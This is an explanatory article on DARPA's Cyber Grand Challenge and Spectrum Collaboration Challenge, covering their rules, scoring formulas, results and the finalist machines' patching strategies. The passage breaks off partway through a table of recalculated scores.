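# DARPA's Machine-Versus-Machine Contests: The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

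## Two contests between autonomous systems

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an arm of the US Department of Defense, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge (2013–2016) and the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (2016–2019), prize competitions for machines that had to operate without human help. *The Ultimate Capture the Flag Game* (Van De Werfhorst, 2015) describes DARPA's job as developing new technology for military use. In the cyber contest, seven systems searched software for security holes, used them to attack one another, and repaired their own copies. In the radio contest, wireless networks from separate teams had to send their traffic through the same crowded part of the radio spectrum.

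An agency that wants a new technology normally picks a contractor and pays for the work. In a prize challenge it publishes a task, a way of scoring and a sum of money, and pays whoever scores best. DARPA's *Announcement of Competition under the America COMPETES Act* (2013) placed the cyber contest under a federal law on such prizes, with no entry fee and $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $750,000 for third. The radio contest later offered the same three sums. (DARPA did also fund some teams in advance in each contest, though it scored everybody alike. And in a footnote to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) the agency promised trophies in case the cash ran out.)

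The model was DARPA's earlier races for driverless vehicles. When DARPA (2013) announced the cyber contest, its program manager, Mike Walker, credited those races with starting the self-driving car. A program page, DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, warned that the first automated defenders would be no match for expert analysts, just as the vehicles of 2004 had not been ready for the highway. The vehicles in the 2004 race had to cope with a desert, while the machines in these two contests had to cope, without human help, with machines that other people had built.

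DARPA's 2014 rules for the Cyber Grand Challenge banned human help in any of the reasoning, and teams that broke the ban faced disqualification. The rules also required teams to share no members, unique technology or financial interest. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016), at 3 p.m. on the day before the final the organisers would cut every team's connection to its own machine, unplug the cable and certify an air gap, meaning that no wire or wireless device linked the machines to the outside. The machines would get no special notice that the final had begun, and DARPA might run them through several competitions, only one of which counted.

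The radio teams also could not intervene during matches, but they were less isolated from each other than the early publicity suggested. Paul Tilghman, who managed the radio contest, said at its launch that the networks would meet "with absolutely no knowledge of each other ahead of time", according to Urgent Communications' *DARPA announces Spectrum Collaboration Challenge at IWCE 2016*. That became less true every year. Teams practised against each other in scrimmages, and after the 2019 championship the winning team's co-lead told DARPA (2019) that his group had been competing against some of the same people since 2014.

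The contests were live in that the machines played each other in real time, but the audience mostly watched a condensed version. The Cyber Grand Challenge final began computing at 9 a.m., and the public show ran from 5 to 8 p.m. on a compressed time scale.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is an input that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is a changed version of the program without the flaw. Heartbleed, for example, was a flaw in a widely used encryption library. A visitor could send a server a short message and claim that it was a long one. The server would send back as many characters as the visitor had claimed, filling the gap with whatever lay next to the message in its memory, which could include passwords. The patch made the program check the claimed length.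 DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that Heartbleed sat in many of the world's systems for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it, and left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft. Analysts put the average delay for such flaws at ten months. DARPA argued for automation because of that delay, since an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and has months to use it.

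Security experts practise these skills in a game called capture the flag. Teams receive flawed software, run their own repaired versions and attack other teams' versions (LegitBS, 2016). The "flag" is a piece of secret data, and a team proves that it broke in by producing a rival's flag. LegitBS then ran the contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Its *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) described DARPA's version as "Capture The Flag for autonomous computers".

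DARPA (2015) reported that human contests usually set about ten programs over 48 hours, while the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round in June 2015 set the machines 131 programs over 24 hours. Between them, the competing systems fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew about, but this total does not show how many any single system missed. Each machine worked alone on the same set of programs and sent back its answers, without facing opponents. DARPA offered the seven finalists dummy opponents to practise against before the final.

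The seven faced each other only in the final, in August 2016. DARPA called each competitor a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, exploits and patches flaws with no human help. Each one had to keep a set of challenge services running, which were small network programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. It received them as compiled code, without the readable source. It could replace any service with a patched version. It could also attack a rival's copy with a proof of vulnerability, an input that proves to the referee that the copy can be taken over or made to leak protected data. It lost availability points whenever one of its own services broke, slowed down or went offline, so a bad patch could lower its score more than the flaw did.

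The Cyber Grand Challenge ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest and released in 2014. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams, Final Event* (2014) described it as incompatible with any other software in the world, so an exploit from the contest could not be used outside it.

### Frequencies, interference and scarcity

A radio signal takes up a range of frequencies, called a band, and a wider band can carry more data per second. Two transmitters within range of each other interfere when they use the same band at the same time. A receiver then picks up the sum of the two signals and may recover neither. Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues, who built one of the competing networks at Purdue University, analysed matches from the last two scrimmages before the championship in *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration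 Challenge* (2020). In those matches, their receivers failed to decode between 27 and 33 percent of the frames (packets of data) they detected. Noise and weak signals caused some of these failures, and the paper does not separate out the share caused by rival networks.

For about a century, regulators have dealt with interference by granting exclusive licences. Each licensee must stay within its band and can expect no one else to use that band across a large region. DARPA's *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* explains that many bands are idle at any given time while others are overcrowded, so the scarcity is partly physical and partly a result of how people divide the spectrum. Microwave Journal's *Colosseum* compares the licences to lanes on a road, and the contest in effect tested whether radios could manage without them.

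Software-defined radio made the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge possible. In such a radio, a program sets the frequency, width and form of the signal and can change them from one moment to the next. The competitors were whole radio networks, which DARPA calls collaborative intelligent radio networks (CIRNs). According to DARPA (2017), the first year's entries included radios that divided the spectrum by frequency, took turns in time, hopped between frequencies or aimed their signals in narrow beams. Networks could also exchange their locations and the frequencies they were using over a separate low-rate link, the collaboration channel, in a common message format called CIL. In some matches they also had to avoid interfering with an incumbent, an existing user of the band such as a radar.

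The matches took place in the Colosseum, a machine with 128 software-defined radios that imitates how signals fade and overlap in a real landscape. DARPA (2017) gave its tuning range as 10 megahertz to 6 gigahertz, which covers both FM broadcasting and Wi-Fi.

### Timeline

The radio contest had a smaller forerunner. DARPA's *What are Innovative Approaches to Adaptive, Software-based Radio Communications?* describes matches in which teams' radio software competed head to head for up to $150,000, without explicit coordination between the radios. DARPA (2016) announced the main contest in March 2016, a few months before the cyber final. DARPA (2018) reported on the main contest's second preliminary event.

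| Date | Contest | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Radio (forerunner) | Teams compete in the first DARPA Spectrum Challenge |
| October 2013 | Cyber | DARPA announces the contest |
| June 2014 | Cyber | DARPA releases DECREE; 35 teams have registered |
| June 2015 | Cyber | 28 teams play the qualifier; seven go through |
| March 2016 | Radio | DARPA announces the contest |
| 4 August 2016 | Cyber | Seven systems play the final; Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, wins |
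| April 2017 | Radio | DARPA presents the Colosseum |
| December 2017 | Radio | First preliminary event: 19 teams, 475 matches, up to three networks at once |
| December 2018 | Radio | Second preliminary event: 15 teams, about 400 matches, three to five networks at once |
| 23 October 2019 | Radio | Ten teams play the championship; GatorWings, from the University of Florida, wins |

### What a rival was worth

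The two contests gave a machine very different reasons to care about its opponents. A game is purely competitive, or zero-sum, when the players' gains and losses add up to the same total whatever happens. With two players this means that there is never an outcome that both would prefer to another. The cyber final came close. A successful proof of vulnerability helped the attacker and hurt the defender, and a good patch took the attacker's gain away again. (It was not exactly zero-sum, since a system that broke its own service by accident lost points that nobody in particular won.)

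Radio is different because two networks can ruin a band for each other. Suppose a band can carry ten units of traffic. If both networks transmit across all of it, each may deliver nothing. If they split it evenly, each delivers five, and if one transmits more aggressively, the split might be seven and three. Both networks do better with any split than with a collision, so they share an interest in reaching an agreement but have conflicting interests over its terms. This makes it a mixed-motive game.

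DARPA designed the scoring to give the teams a common interest. No network in a match could collect its own score until every network had reached a set score, called the ensemble threshold. As a result, Jameel and colleagues wrote, "no team can win simply by being greedy". At the launch, Tilghman stressed that earlier DARPA challenges had rewarded teams that dominated, but in this one "the team that shares most intelligently is going to win".

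Despite its name, the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge was also a competition. The prize money was fixed, so one team's first place was another team's second, just as in the cyber contest. In each early round of the championship, the two lowest scorers played off to decide which was eliminated. GatorWings finished one point ahead of the runner-up, MarmotE, a margin worth a million dollars. A team that wanted to win had good reason to help its neighbours up to the threshold, but the prizes gave it no reason to help them further.

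### Three ways to be surprised

People who cite these contests often do so because the machines behaved in ways nobody had planned. Such behavior can result from adaptation during a match, redesign between matches, or malfunction.

The machines adapt to each other while they run, without anyone changing their code. When one radio network moves to a quieter frequency, its neighbour detects it and moves as well, and the two may settle or may keep moving in response to each other. This can happen even with fixed rules and no learning, as long as what one machine senses depends on what the other does. The organisers expected effects of this kind. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Spectrum Collaboration Challenge at APL* (Yuan and Schmidt, 2019), written for the laboratory that built the Colosseum, lists the evaluation of "emergent (unpredicted) AI responses" among the Colosseum's purposes.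 That is only a statement of intent, and the first preliminary event provides better evidence. There, the best teams' radios adjusted to one another well when two networks shared the spectrum but ran into conflict when there were three. Tilghman explained that three different technologies have fewer strategies in common that suit them all.

People do the redesigning. After that event, ten teams each received $750,000, and all had a year of access to the Colosseum, including scrimmages that let them test their designs against the others. GatorWings placed fifth and sixth in the two preliminary tournaments and then won, which DARPA attributed to a better design in the final year. Engineers who study a rival and then rewrite their own machine can produce an escalation that none of them wanted, but it takes weeks or months, and a person decides to take each step.

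DARPA planned for malfunctions in the cyber final. A hardware failure would not automatically stop play, and if a system failed catastrophically, the referees might try to reinstall it from a sealed disc without the team's help. To a spectator, a crashed system looks much like a working one whose strategy is to do nothing.

The Purdue team's radios changed channel 35 times per link on average in Scrimmage 4, when the engineers had randomised the factors behind channel choice, and only 21 times in Scrimmage 5, when they had fixed the strategy. From the match records alone, the drop could be mistaken for the radios learning to settle down among their neighbours.

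Adaptation during a match, a year of redesign, and a crash raise different fears and call for different remedies, so confusing them matters. Adaptation during a match is direct evidence about the risk of a "flash war", a hypothetical conflict that escalates through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene. A year of redesign is evidence about arms races between engineers, who had time to intervene and chose to compete. A crash is a reason for better testing, which a team can mostly do on its own, whereas adaptation only shows up when the machines run together.

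That last difference suggests running the same software again without the rival as a rough test. Adaptation will disappear, while a malfunction will often remain. The test fails in one important case, when a bug stays hidden until a rival's unusual input triggers it. Exploits cause such malfunctions on purpose. Sorting out these cases requires logs, and the cyber contest has much better records available. DARPA undertook to release the record of the final into the public domain, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive offers the programs, submissions and scores for download. The Purdue data are rich but come from ten radios on one side of each match.

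## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

According to Davidson (2017), in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, 104 teams started the Cyber Grand Challenge, 28 played the qualifying round on 3 June 2015 and seven reached the final. Jack Davidson, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, co-led one of the seven. Teams could enter on one of two tracks. DARPA chose and funded proposal-track teams based on their written proposals, while any eligible team could register for the open track without funding. DARPA planned to give $750,000 to each open-track team that reached the final, while the funded finalists kept their funding.

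For each of the qualifier's 131 programs, a machine had to return a repaired copy and could add an input that crashed the original. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who helped design the scoring, explain in *House Rules* that it multiplied three numbers for each program. A copy that worked as well as the original earned 1 for availability, and a damaged or slow copy earned less. Security was 0 unless the copy blocked at least one of the organisers' attacks, and it reached 2 if the copy blocked all of those and every attack that other teams had sent in. A working crash input doubled the result. A perfect repair therefore scored 2, or 4 with a working crash input. A team that only attacked, or that sent the program back unchanged, scored 0.

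Because anyone could enter online, the organisers worried that a team might register many fake rivals and have them submit attacks it already knew how to block. Price and colleagues therefore limited the effect of other teams' attacks to half a point of the two available for security.

To qualify, a team needed a technical paper as well as a high score, and DARPA staff visited each team with new programs for its machine to analyse. The finalists then had to pass three trials against a simulated opponent, which tested whether a machine could install, defend and attack a service through the contest's equipment. Teams could prepare their patches for the trials by hand.

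### A private operating system

DARPA was paying for machines that write working attacks, and it had promised to publish everything they wrote. This was reasonable only if the attacks would not work outside the contest.

A program can do very little alone. To read from a network or obtain more memory it has to send a request to the operating system in an agreed binary form, which engineers call the application binary interface. DECREE, the system that DARPA built for the contest, had its own interface. A service compiled for DECREE will not run on an ordinary Windows or Linux computer, because its requests mean nothing there. The attacks had the same limitation, since each proof of vulnerability in the final had to be a DECREE program too, as Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* explains. (Lunge Technology is the company that compiled the event archive.)

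The challenge services were also original. They did familiar jobs such as transferring files but used newly invented protocols, so their flaws existed nowhere else, and a contest exploit rewritten for Linux would have had no target.

Despite its incompatibility, DECREE was a layer over an open-source operating system that was still receiving security updates, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions* (2016). DARPA refused to name a final version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, because it wanted to be able to fix security holes in it up to and during the final. It also warned that approaches that relied on quirks of the hardware or kernel might fail.

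These measures contained the exploits but not the methods, which DARPA did not want to contain. Price and colleagues list as a design goal that industry should be able to adopt the resulting prototypes. Davidson writes that the systems identified and patched critical flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes. The organisers wrote all the programs from scratch, so this must have been a reconstruction of Heartbleed, but a technique that finds it in a DECREE program can presumably be adapted to find similar flaws in real programs.

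The machines sat behind the air gap on a stage in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom. Data could move only outward, partly through a robot that handled discs. The hotel's technicians usually hide their cables, but DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style* quotes one of them saying that the organisers wanted everything in the open so that nobody could suspect a hidden input.

DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016) for the CGC Final Event (CFE) warned that "unexpected results may occur" because the seven machines had never before interacted inside the contest's infrastructure.

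### One round, step by step

Each round lasted 270 seconds and was followed by a break of at least 30 seconds for scoring. The referees could lengthen the break if something looked wrong.

At the start of a round the referees' system issued any new challenge services. Every machine had a server of its own and ran an identical copy of each service on it. The rules allowed up to 30 services at a time, but there were 15 in play in nearly every round, as fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, worked out from DARPA's raw data. (fuzyll is the pseudonym of an analyst whose employer had also worked on the contest.)

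The referees then ran as many as 1,050 tests on each copy of a service, sending legitimate requests with known correct answers. Rivals' proofs of vulnerability arrived in the same traffic. Each machine received a read-only copy of the traffic to its own server, but DARPA masked the senders, so the machine had to tell attacks from tests by their content alone.

Each machine could also download its rivals' patched programs one round before they went into service. The organisers called this consensus evaluation. They wanted defences that would hold up under inspection, though the rule also encouraged copying and deception.

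While all this was going on, a machine could submit three kinds of thing:

- a patched replacement for any of its services
- a network filter, which is a set of rules for blocking or altering traffic before it reaches a service
- a proof of vulnerability aimed at a particular rival's copy of a service, which the referees would launch up to ten times in a round

A proof could succeed in two ways. It could crash the rival's service while forcing chosen values into one other register and the processor's instruction pointer, which determines what code runs next. This represented taking over a computer. Or it could extract four consecutive bytes from a protected page of random data, which represented stealing a secret such as a password. The data changed every time the program started, so bytes extracted from an earlier run were useless.

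These submissions took effect after a delay. If a machine submitted a proof and a patch in round 20, the referees launched the proof in round 21. The patched service was offline and earned nothing throughout round 21, while rivals inspected the patch, and it started running in round 22. Submitting a network filter also took the service offline for a round.

New services followed a slightly different schedule, which favoured fast attackers. If a service appeared in round 20, rivals could attack it in round 21, but the earliest possible patch took effect only in round 23, after the service had spent a round offline. Every machine therefore had to run the original, flawed version for at least one round while rivals could attack it.

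Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* shows that in round 4 of the final itself, five of the seven machines made a total of ten replacements across five different services. For round 34, it lists only three replacements, along with one service that entered play and one that left.

### The scoring formula

DARPA's rules of 2014 left the formula for the final to be announced later, and it was oddly hard to find afterwards. fuzyll noticed that the broadcast had displayed two contradictory versions. The brochure for the audience, DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, and the paper by Price and colleagues agree, however. For each service in each round, a machine earned

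score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for function and one for performance. The function score depended on the share of tests the service passed. The performance score depended on the service's largest increase over the original in memory, processor time, elapsed time or file size, with file size counted at a quarter weight. The first 5 percent of overhead carried no penalty. Both scores fell more than proportionally as tests failed or overhead grew.

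Security was 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the machine's copy that round, and 1 if at least one did.

A machine's evaluation score was 1 plus the fraction of its six rivals whose copies it broke, giving 1 for none and 2 for all six. The product could therefore range from 0 to 400.

The table follows one imaginary service through one round. The seven machines, A to G, and their numbers are invented.

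| Machine | What happened | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs a good patch; its proof breaks D, E and F | 1 | 2 | 1 + 3/6 = 1.5 | 300 |
| B | Runs a patch that is too slow | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 160 |
| C | Submitted a patch last round, so its service is offline | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Runs the original, which A breaks; its own proof breaks E and F | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2/6 = 1.33 | 133 |
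| E | Runs the original, which A and D break | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| F | Runs the original, which A and D break | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| G | Runs a good patch and attacks nobody | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |

Because the score is a product, C would score 0 even if it had successfully attacked all its rivals. E and F lose no more from two successful attacks than they would from one.

Now suppose that G finds a proof that works against A. A's security falls from 2 to 1 and its score from 300 to 150, so it loses more than the 100 points that its own attacks had earned. G's score rises from 200 to 233, less than a quarter of what A loses. Successful attacks removed more points from the game than they created, which is another reason the final was not strictly zero-sum. But because the prizes depended only on rank, a machine could still benefit from a rival's loss even if it gained almost no points itself.

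The table also shows how the final differed from the qualifier. In the qualifier, the organisers tested every repair with their own attacks, and a machine that left a program alone scored 0 for it. In the final, the only attacks came from the other machines, so patching a service helped only if a rival could exploit the original. If no rival had found a working proof for this service, the unpatched program would have earned 200, the same as a perfect patch.

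### 4 August 2016

The final started at 9:00:45 a.m. Las Vegas time. Every machine had landed at least one successful proof by round 5, according to DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016). One of the two water pumps failed in round 60, and the referees continued with the other because a repair would have required shutting everything down. In round 71 they paused play for about 20 minutes to investigate a complaint about Mayhem's attacks.

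The machines completed all 96 scheduled rounds at 6:13 p.m., after nine hours and twelve minutes. At the minimum of five minutes a round, this would have taken eight hours. The contest could have ended after 40 rounds if something had gone badly wrong, and it would have had to end soon after 7 p.m. regardless.

DARPA (2016) published the ranking and the prizes, and fuzyll extracted the scores from the raw data. The last column, from Davidson's slides, gives each machine's rank among the seven on the separate parts of the score.

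| Place | Machine | Team | Score | Prize | Rank in security / evaluation / availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure, a company founded on research at Carnegie Mellon University | 270,042 | $2 million | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx, from the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | 262,036 | $1 million | 1 / 4 / 2 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish, which began as a hacking team at the University of California, Santa Barbara | 254,452 | $750,000 | 2 / 1 / 5 |
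| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red, engineers from the defence company Raytheon | 251,759 | none | 3 / 3 / 4 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu, from Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne | 247,534 | none | 4 / 2 / 6 |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS, two researchers from Moscow, Idaho | 246,437 | none | 7 / 7 / 3 |
| 7 | Crspy | disekt, a capture-the-flag team based in Athens, Georgia | 236,248 | none | 5 / 5 / 7 |

The margins were narrow. Mayhem beat Xandra by 8,006 points, or 3 percent of Mayhem's score. Mechanical Phish beat Rubeus by 2,693 points, about 1 percent, to win the $750,000 third prize. The last-place machine finished within 13 percent of Mayhem's score.

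All seven machines scored far below the 568,800 points that perfect play would have earned. Mayhem averaged about 190 points per service per round, slightly less than the 200 that an intact service earned by running undisturbed. The machines broke only 20 of the services all day, so most of every machine's score came from these default points, and the machines differed mainly in how many of them they gave up. fuzyll estimates that a machine that did nothing at all would have scored 258,500, enough for third place. The estimate assumes that the idle machine would have been vulnerable to every proof that worked on at least one competitor, and to no others.

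The ranking is therefore a poor measure of hacking skill. Mayhem, the winner, came sixth of seven in both defending its services and attacking others, but first in keeping its services running. A fault that kept most of its attacks out of the later rounds partly explains its weak attack record. By fuzyll's round-by-round figures, Mayhem led Xandra by 9,003 points after 40 rounds, then lost about 1,000 points of that lead over the remaining 56.

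Third place depended on two short drops in scoring. Rubeus earned only 3,099 points from rounds 27 to 29, and Mechanical Phish earned only 3,808 from rounds 40 to 42. By fuzyll's estimate, an idle machine would have earned more than 8,000 in either stretch. Without its drop, which lasted about a quarter of an hour, Rubeus would very probably have taken third place.

The close scores made it harder for the referees to confirm the results. DARPA's verification team rechecked the scores overnight and found a discrepancy between third and fourth place. Several proofs had failed every time during the final but succeeded every time in the check. The referees traced this to a bug in the checking system, which had been testing the wrong copies of some services. A smaller discrepancy turned up the next day, and DARPA did not confirm third place until 7 August, though first and second were never in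 doubt.

The organisers of the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest invited Mayhem to compete against that year's human teams. Walker, the program manager, predicted that any finish except last "would be shocking". Mayhem finished last of the 15 teams in Davidson's table, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555, but it was only 1,321 points behind the team above it.

### What the event archive holds

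Accounts of the final disagree on the number of challenges and rounds. A year later, Tyler Nighswander, a member of the Mayhem team, wrote of "around 100 or so" challenges in *CGC Wrapup Video* (Nighswander, 2017), on a security mailing list. The event archive gives 82, as do Price and colleagues. The raw data support 82. The final scored 1,422 combinations of a challenge and a round, but 100 challenges would have produced at least 1,500, since Lunge Technology states that each stayed in play for at least 15 rounds. The final had 96 rounds, although some press accounts give 95, probably because the numbering starts at zero.

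Besides the scores, the archive contains each program's source code, compiled version, tests and its authors' own proofs of vulnerability. For the final, it also has every replacement, filter and proof that the machines used, with a recording of the path each successful proof took through the target. The raw data total 37 gigabytes and include the temperature of the cooling water.

In *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*, Brooks (2017) compares the contest's collection of challenge programs to the standard set of handwritten digits that machine-learning researchers use for testing. She argues that researchers had previously tested their security tools on different software and platforms, which made the results hard to compare.

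DARPA also took steps to show that the contest was fair. Before the final, it published cryptographic hashes of the scoring formula and the service schedule so that anyone could later check that neither had changed. Random numbers determined the protected data and the timing of the tests, and DARPA computed their starting value from eight phrases, one from each team and one of its own. Because the starting value was known, the organisers could replay a round and expect the same scores.

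The archive is still the organisers' own account. Its named author, Brian Caswell, was one of the referees, and fuzyll accepted the official scores without recomputing them. The archive is also much better at showing what a machine did than why. For instance, it can show that a machine replaced a service in a given round, but the teams' reasons for building the machine that way come mostly from interviews the organisers held afterwards and from what the teams have published.

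## Deciding when a patch was worth its cost

The teams have explained their patching decisions better than most of their other choices, and those decisions probably affected the ranking more than hacking skill did. A machine that patched a service accepted a certain loss of one round's points to avoid losses that might never happen.

A machine that patched a service could lose more than the 200 points that an undisturbed service earned in a round. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account of Mechanical Phish in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, reports that the referees also suspended the machine's attacks on a service while the patched version waited to start. A machine that was breaking all six rivals' copies therefore lost 400 points.

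A patch could also leave the service worse than before. The contest's programs were so small that, according to Price and colleagues, a single extra page of memory could push the availability score to zero. To leave some room for patches, the organisers put a PDF document inside every service, along with a routine that read through it. Where a service needed neither, a machine could remove both, add heavy protection and still use less memory and time than the original. Removing them was risky because some services also used data from the PDF elsewhere. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, also by the Shellphish team, recall that DARPA would not confirm whether the file would be there in the final.

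DARPA also kept the exact performance penalty secret to stop teams from designing around it. As Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out, secrecy makes sense when people can adapt once play begins, but these machines had to rely on whatever guess their builders had made. The teams could check their guesses only in unannounced practice sessions of about five rounds each. Slow patches had already kept one of the teams that crashed the most programs in the qualifier out of the final.

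Network filters slowed traffic by an amount nobody could measure beforehand, and Team Shellphish counts only two teams that used them.

### The break-even point

The scoring rule determines when a patch improves a team's score. Let N be the number of rounds a service has left, including the one it would spend offline for the patch. Let p be the chance that at least one rival breaks the unpatched copy in a given round. Assume for now that the patch blocks every attack and does not slow the service.

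The unpatched copy earns 200 points in a quiet round and 100 in a round when a rival breaks it, an average of 100 × (2 − p). The patched copy earns nothing in the first round and 200 in each of the other N − 1. Patching therefore pays when

200 × (N − 1) > 100 × N × (2 − p)

which simplifies to p × N > 2. In words, rivals must be likely to break the old copy in more than two of the remaining rounds. The machine's own attacks multiply both sides equally, so they leave the threshold where it is.

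If rivals are certain to break the service every round, patching is worthwhile with three rounds left, because the patched copy earns 0 + 200 + 200 = 400 points and the unpatched one earns 300. With two rounds left, both earn the same. If a break is less certain, more rounds must remain for the patch to be worthwhile. Team Shellphish understood the rules to guarantee each service only ten rounds in play. The offline round was the third of these at the earliest, which left N = 8 rounds including the offline one, so p, the chance of a break in each round, had to exceed 25 percent. In practice the services lasted about 17 rounds on average, which makes N about 15 and the threshold about 13 percent.

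Now suppose that the patch lowers availability to some value a. Each later round earns 200 × a, and the condition becomes

p > 2 × (1 − a) + 2a / N

The table gives the chance of a successful attack per round above which patching pays.

| Availability after the patch | 5 rounds left | 8 rounds left | 15 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 48% | 34% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 43% | 32% |
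| 0.80 | 72% | 60% | 51% |

With 15 rounds left, losing a tenth of availability more than doubles the threshold for patching. A patch that cuts availability to one half can never raise the score, because an unpatched service that rivals break every round still scores 100.

Patching early was not the only alternative to never patching. A machine could also wait until somebody broke the service. Suppose that a rival first succeeds in round 20 and the machine finds out when the round ends. It submits a patch in round 21, spends round 22 offline and is safe from round 23. Compared with an undisturbed service it has lost 100, 100 and 200 points, or 400 in all. A perfect patch installed before any attack costs 200, but the machine pays that for every service, including the ones nobody would ever have attacked. Waiting is therefore cheaper when rivals break fewer than half of the services. (If the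 machine notices in time to respond within round 20, waiting costs 300 and the dividing line moves up to two thirds.)

In the final, the machines broke 20 of the 82 services, or 24 percent. Price and colleagues conclude from this that patching only in response to an attack would have scored higher, though early patching might have been right in a contest with more working attacks.

The best policy in hindsight required a machine to know when it had been exploited, and the machines mostly lacked that information. DARPA reported when a service crashed, but Team Shellphish found that crashes did not reliably indicate a successful exploit, and that replaying the recorded traffic to check was hard because the services behaved in complicated ways.

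### Mechanical Phish, Xandra and Mayhem

Before the final, Mechanical Phish's builders considered four policies: never patch, patch when exploited, patch after launching an attack of their own, and always patch. They chose to always patch because they expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the services. That was roughly the share of programs that had been crashed in the qualifier, and also the share of DARPA's practice programs that Mechanical Phish could exploit. By the arithmetic above, patching everything is the right choice at 70 percent, but the actual share was about a third of that.

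Mechanical Phish considered patching each service in that service's second round of play. If it had no exploit ready, it immediately installed the available patch that was likely to run fastest. If it had an exploit, it delayed the patch by a round so that it could attack first. It then monitored the availability scores, and if they fell below a set level, it restored the original program and never patched that service again.

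Team Shellphish decided not to test Mechanical Phish's patches for speed or function in the final, because fewer than 2 percent had broken a program or slowed it badly in trials on the qualifier's programs. During the final, the machine produced patches for 78 of the 82 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it too much. A timing bug also made it submit different patches for the same service in successive rounds, and each one took the service offline for another round. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost around 17,000 points to offline rounds, more than the 15,590-point gap between Mechanical Phish and first place.

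The worst stretch came after round 39, when Mechanical Phish patched one more service and the measured performance of all its other patched services collapsed for two rounds. It responded by withdrawing every patch, which took the services offline again and reopened the flaws. This explains the drop in its score from round 40 to 42. Team Shellphish blames "cross-talk" in DARPA's measurements and says that two other teams had the same problem. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed machine, apparently the same one, that replaced all but three services and wrongly withdrew patches with perfect availability. They attribute the problem to one of the team's own services, which was using too much of the processor that all of them shared. In either case, the machine's rule judged each service separately when the services were slowing each other down.

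The organisers' article describes two other policies that went wrong. One unnamed team patched only after signs of a successful attack, which is close to the ideal. But its machine left broken patches in place even when they scored zero, because at the last minute the team had removed the code that handled poor availability. Another team replaced half of its services whether or not anyone had attacked them, and usually responded to a bad score by uploading another replacement.

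Davidson, who co-led Xandra's team, estimated how many points each machine's defence had lost and gained. He separated the services that nobody broke, where a patch could only lose points, from those that somebody broke. The last two columns below come from Team Shellphish and show how often rivals broke each machine's services. A "broken round" is one service broken in one round.

| Machine | Points from defending services nobody broke | Points from defending services somebody broke | Net | Own services broken | Broken rounds |
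|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 | 16 | 160 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 | 14 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 | 12 | 68 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 | 15 | 87 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 | 16 | 104 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 | 18 | 189 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 | 17 | 127 |

Davidson's slides do not explain the calculation. Taken at face value, though, only the top two finishers gained anything by defending themselves.

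Team Shellphish guessed that Xandra did well because it could detect attacks and patched only after detecting one. The first column is evidence against this, because Xandra lost 13,441 points on services that nobody broke, where a machine that waited for attacks should have lost very little. Patching each of those 62 services once, with no slowdown, would have lost it 62 × 200 = 12,400 points. So Xandra probably patched widely and early, like Mechanical Phish, but with better patches, since Mechanical Phish lost about twice that minimum on the same services.

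Xandra's design fits this reading. A component called GameMaster chose which patches to submit and when to roll them back. The patches combined general protections, which make a whole class of attacks harder, with repairs for particular flaws, and an optimiser reduced their performance overhead. By Davidson's count, a rival got past these defences on only one service, for one round. If so, nearly all of the 61 rounds in which Xandra was broken must have come while an original program was running.

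According to Team Shellphish, Mayhem patched only ten services, and the 477 points it lost on services nobody broke amount to little more than two offline rounds. Lunge Technology's record lists two Mayhem replacements as early as round 4, so it was selective but not slow. The scores cannot show whether it was reacting to an attack or had found the flaws itself. Rivals broke its services far more often than Xandra's, but it lost only about 100 points in each broken round. Some of Mayhem's restraint was accidental, because a fault stopped it from doing anything in roughly the last 30 rounds.

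### What a machine that never patched would have scored

Team Shellphish recalculated Mechanical Phish's result under three other policies. The first two keep its attacks as they were.

| Policy | Recalculated score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 254,452 | third |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | second |
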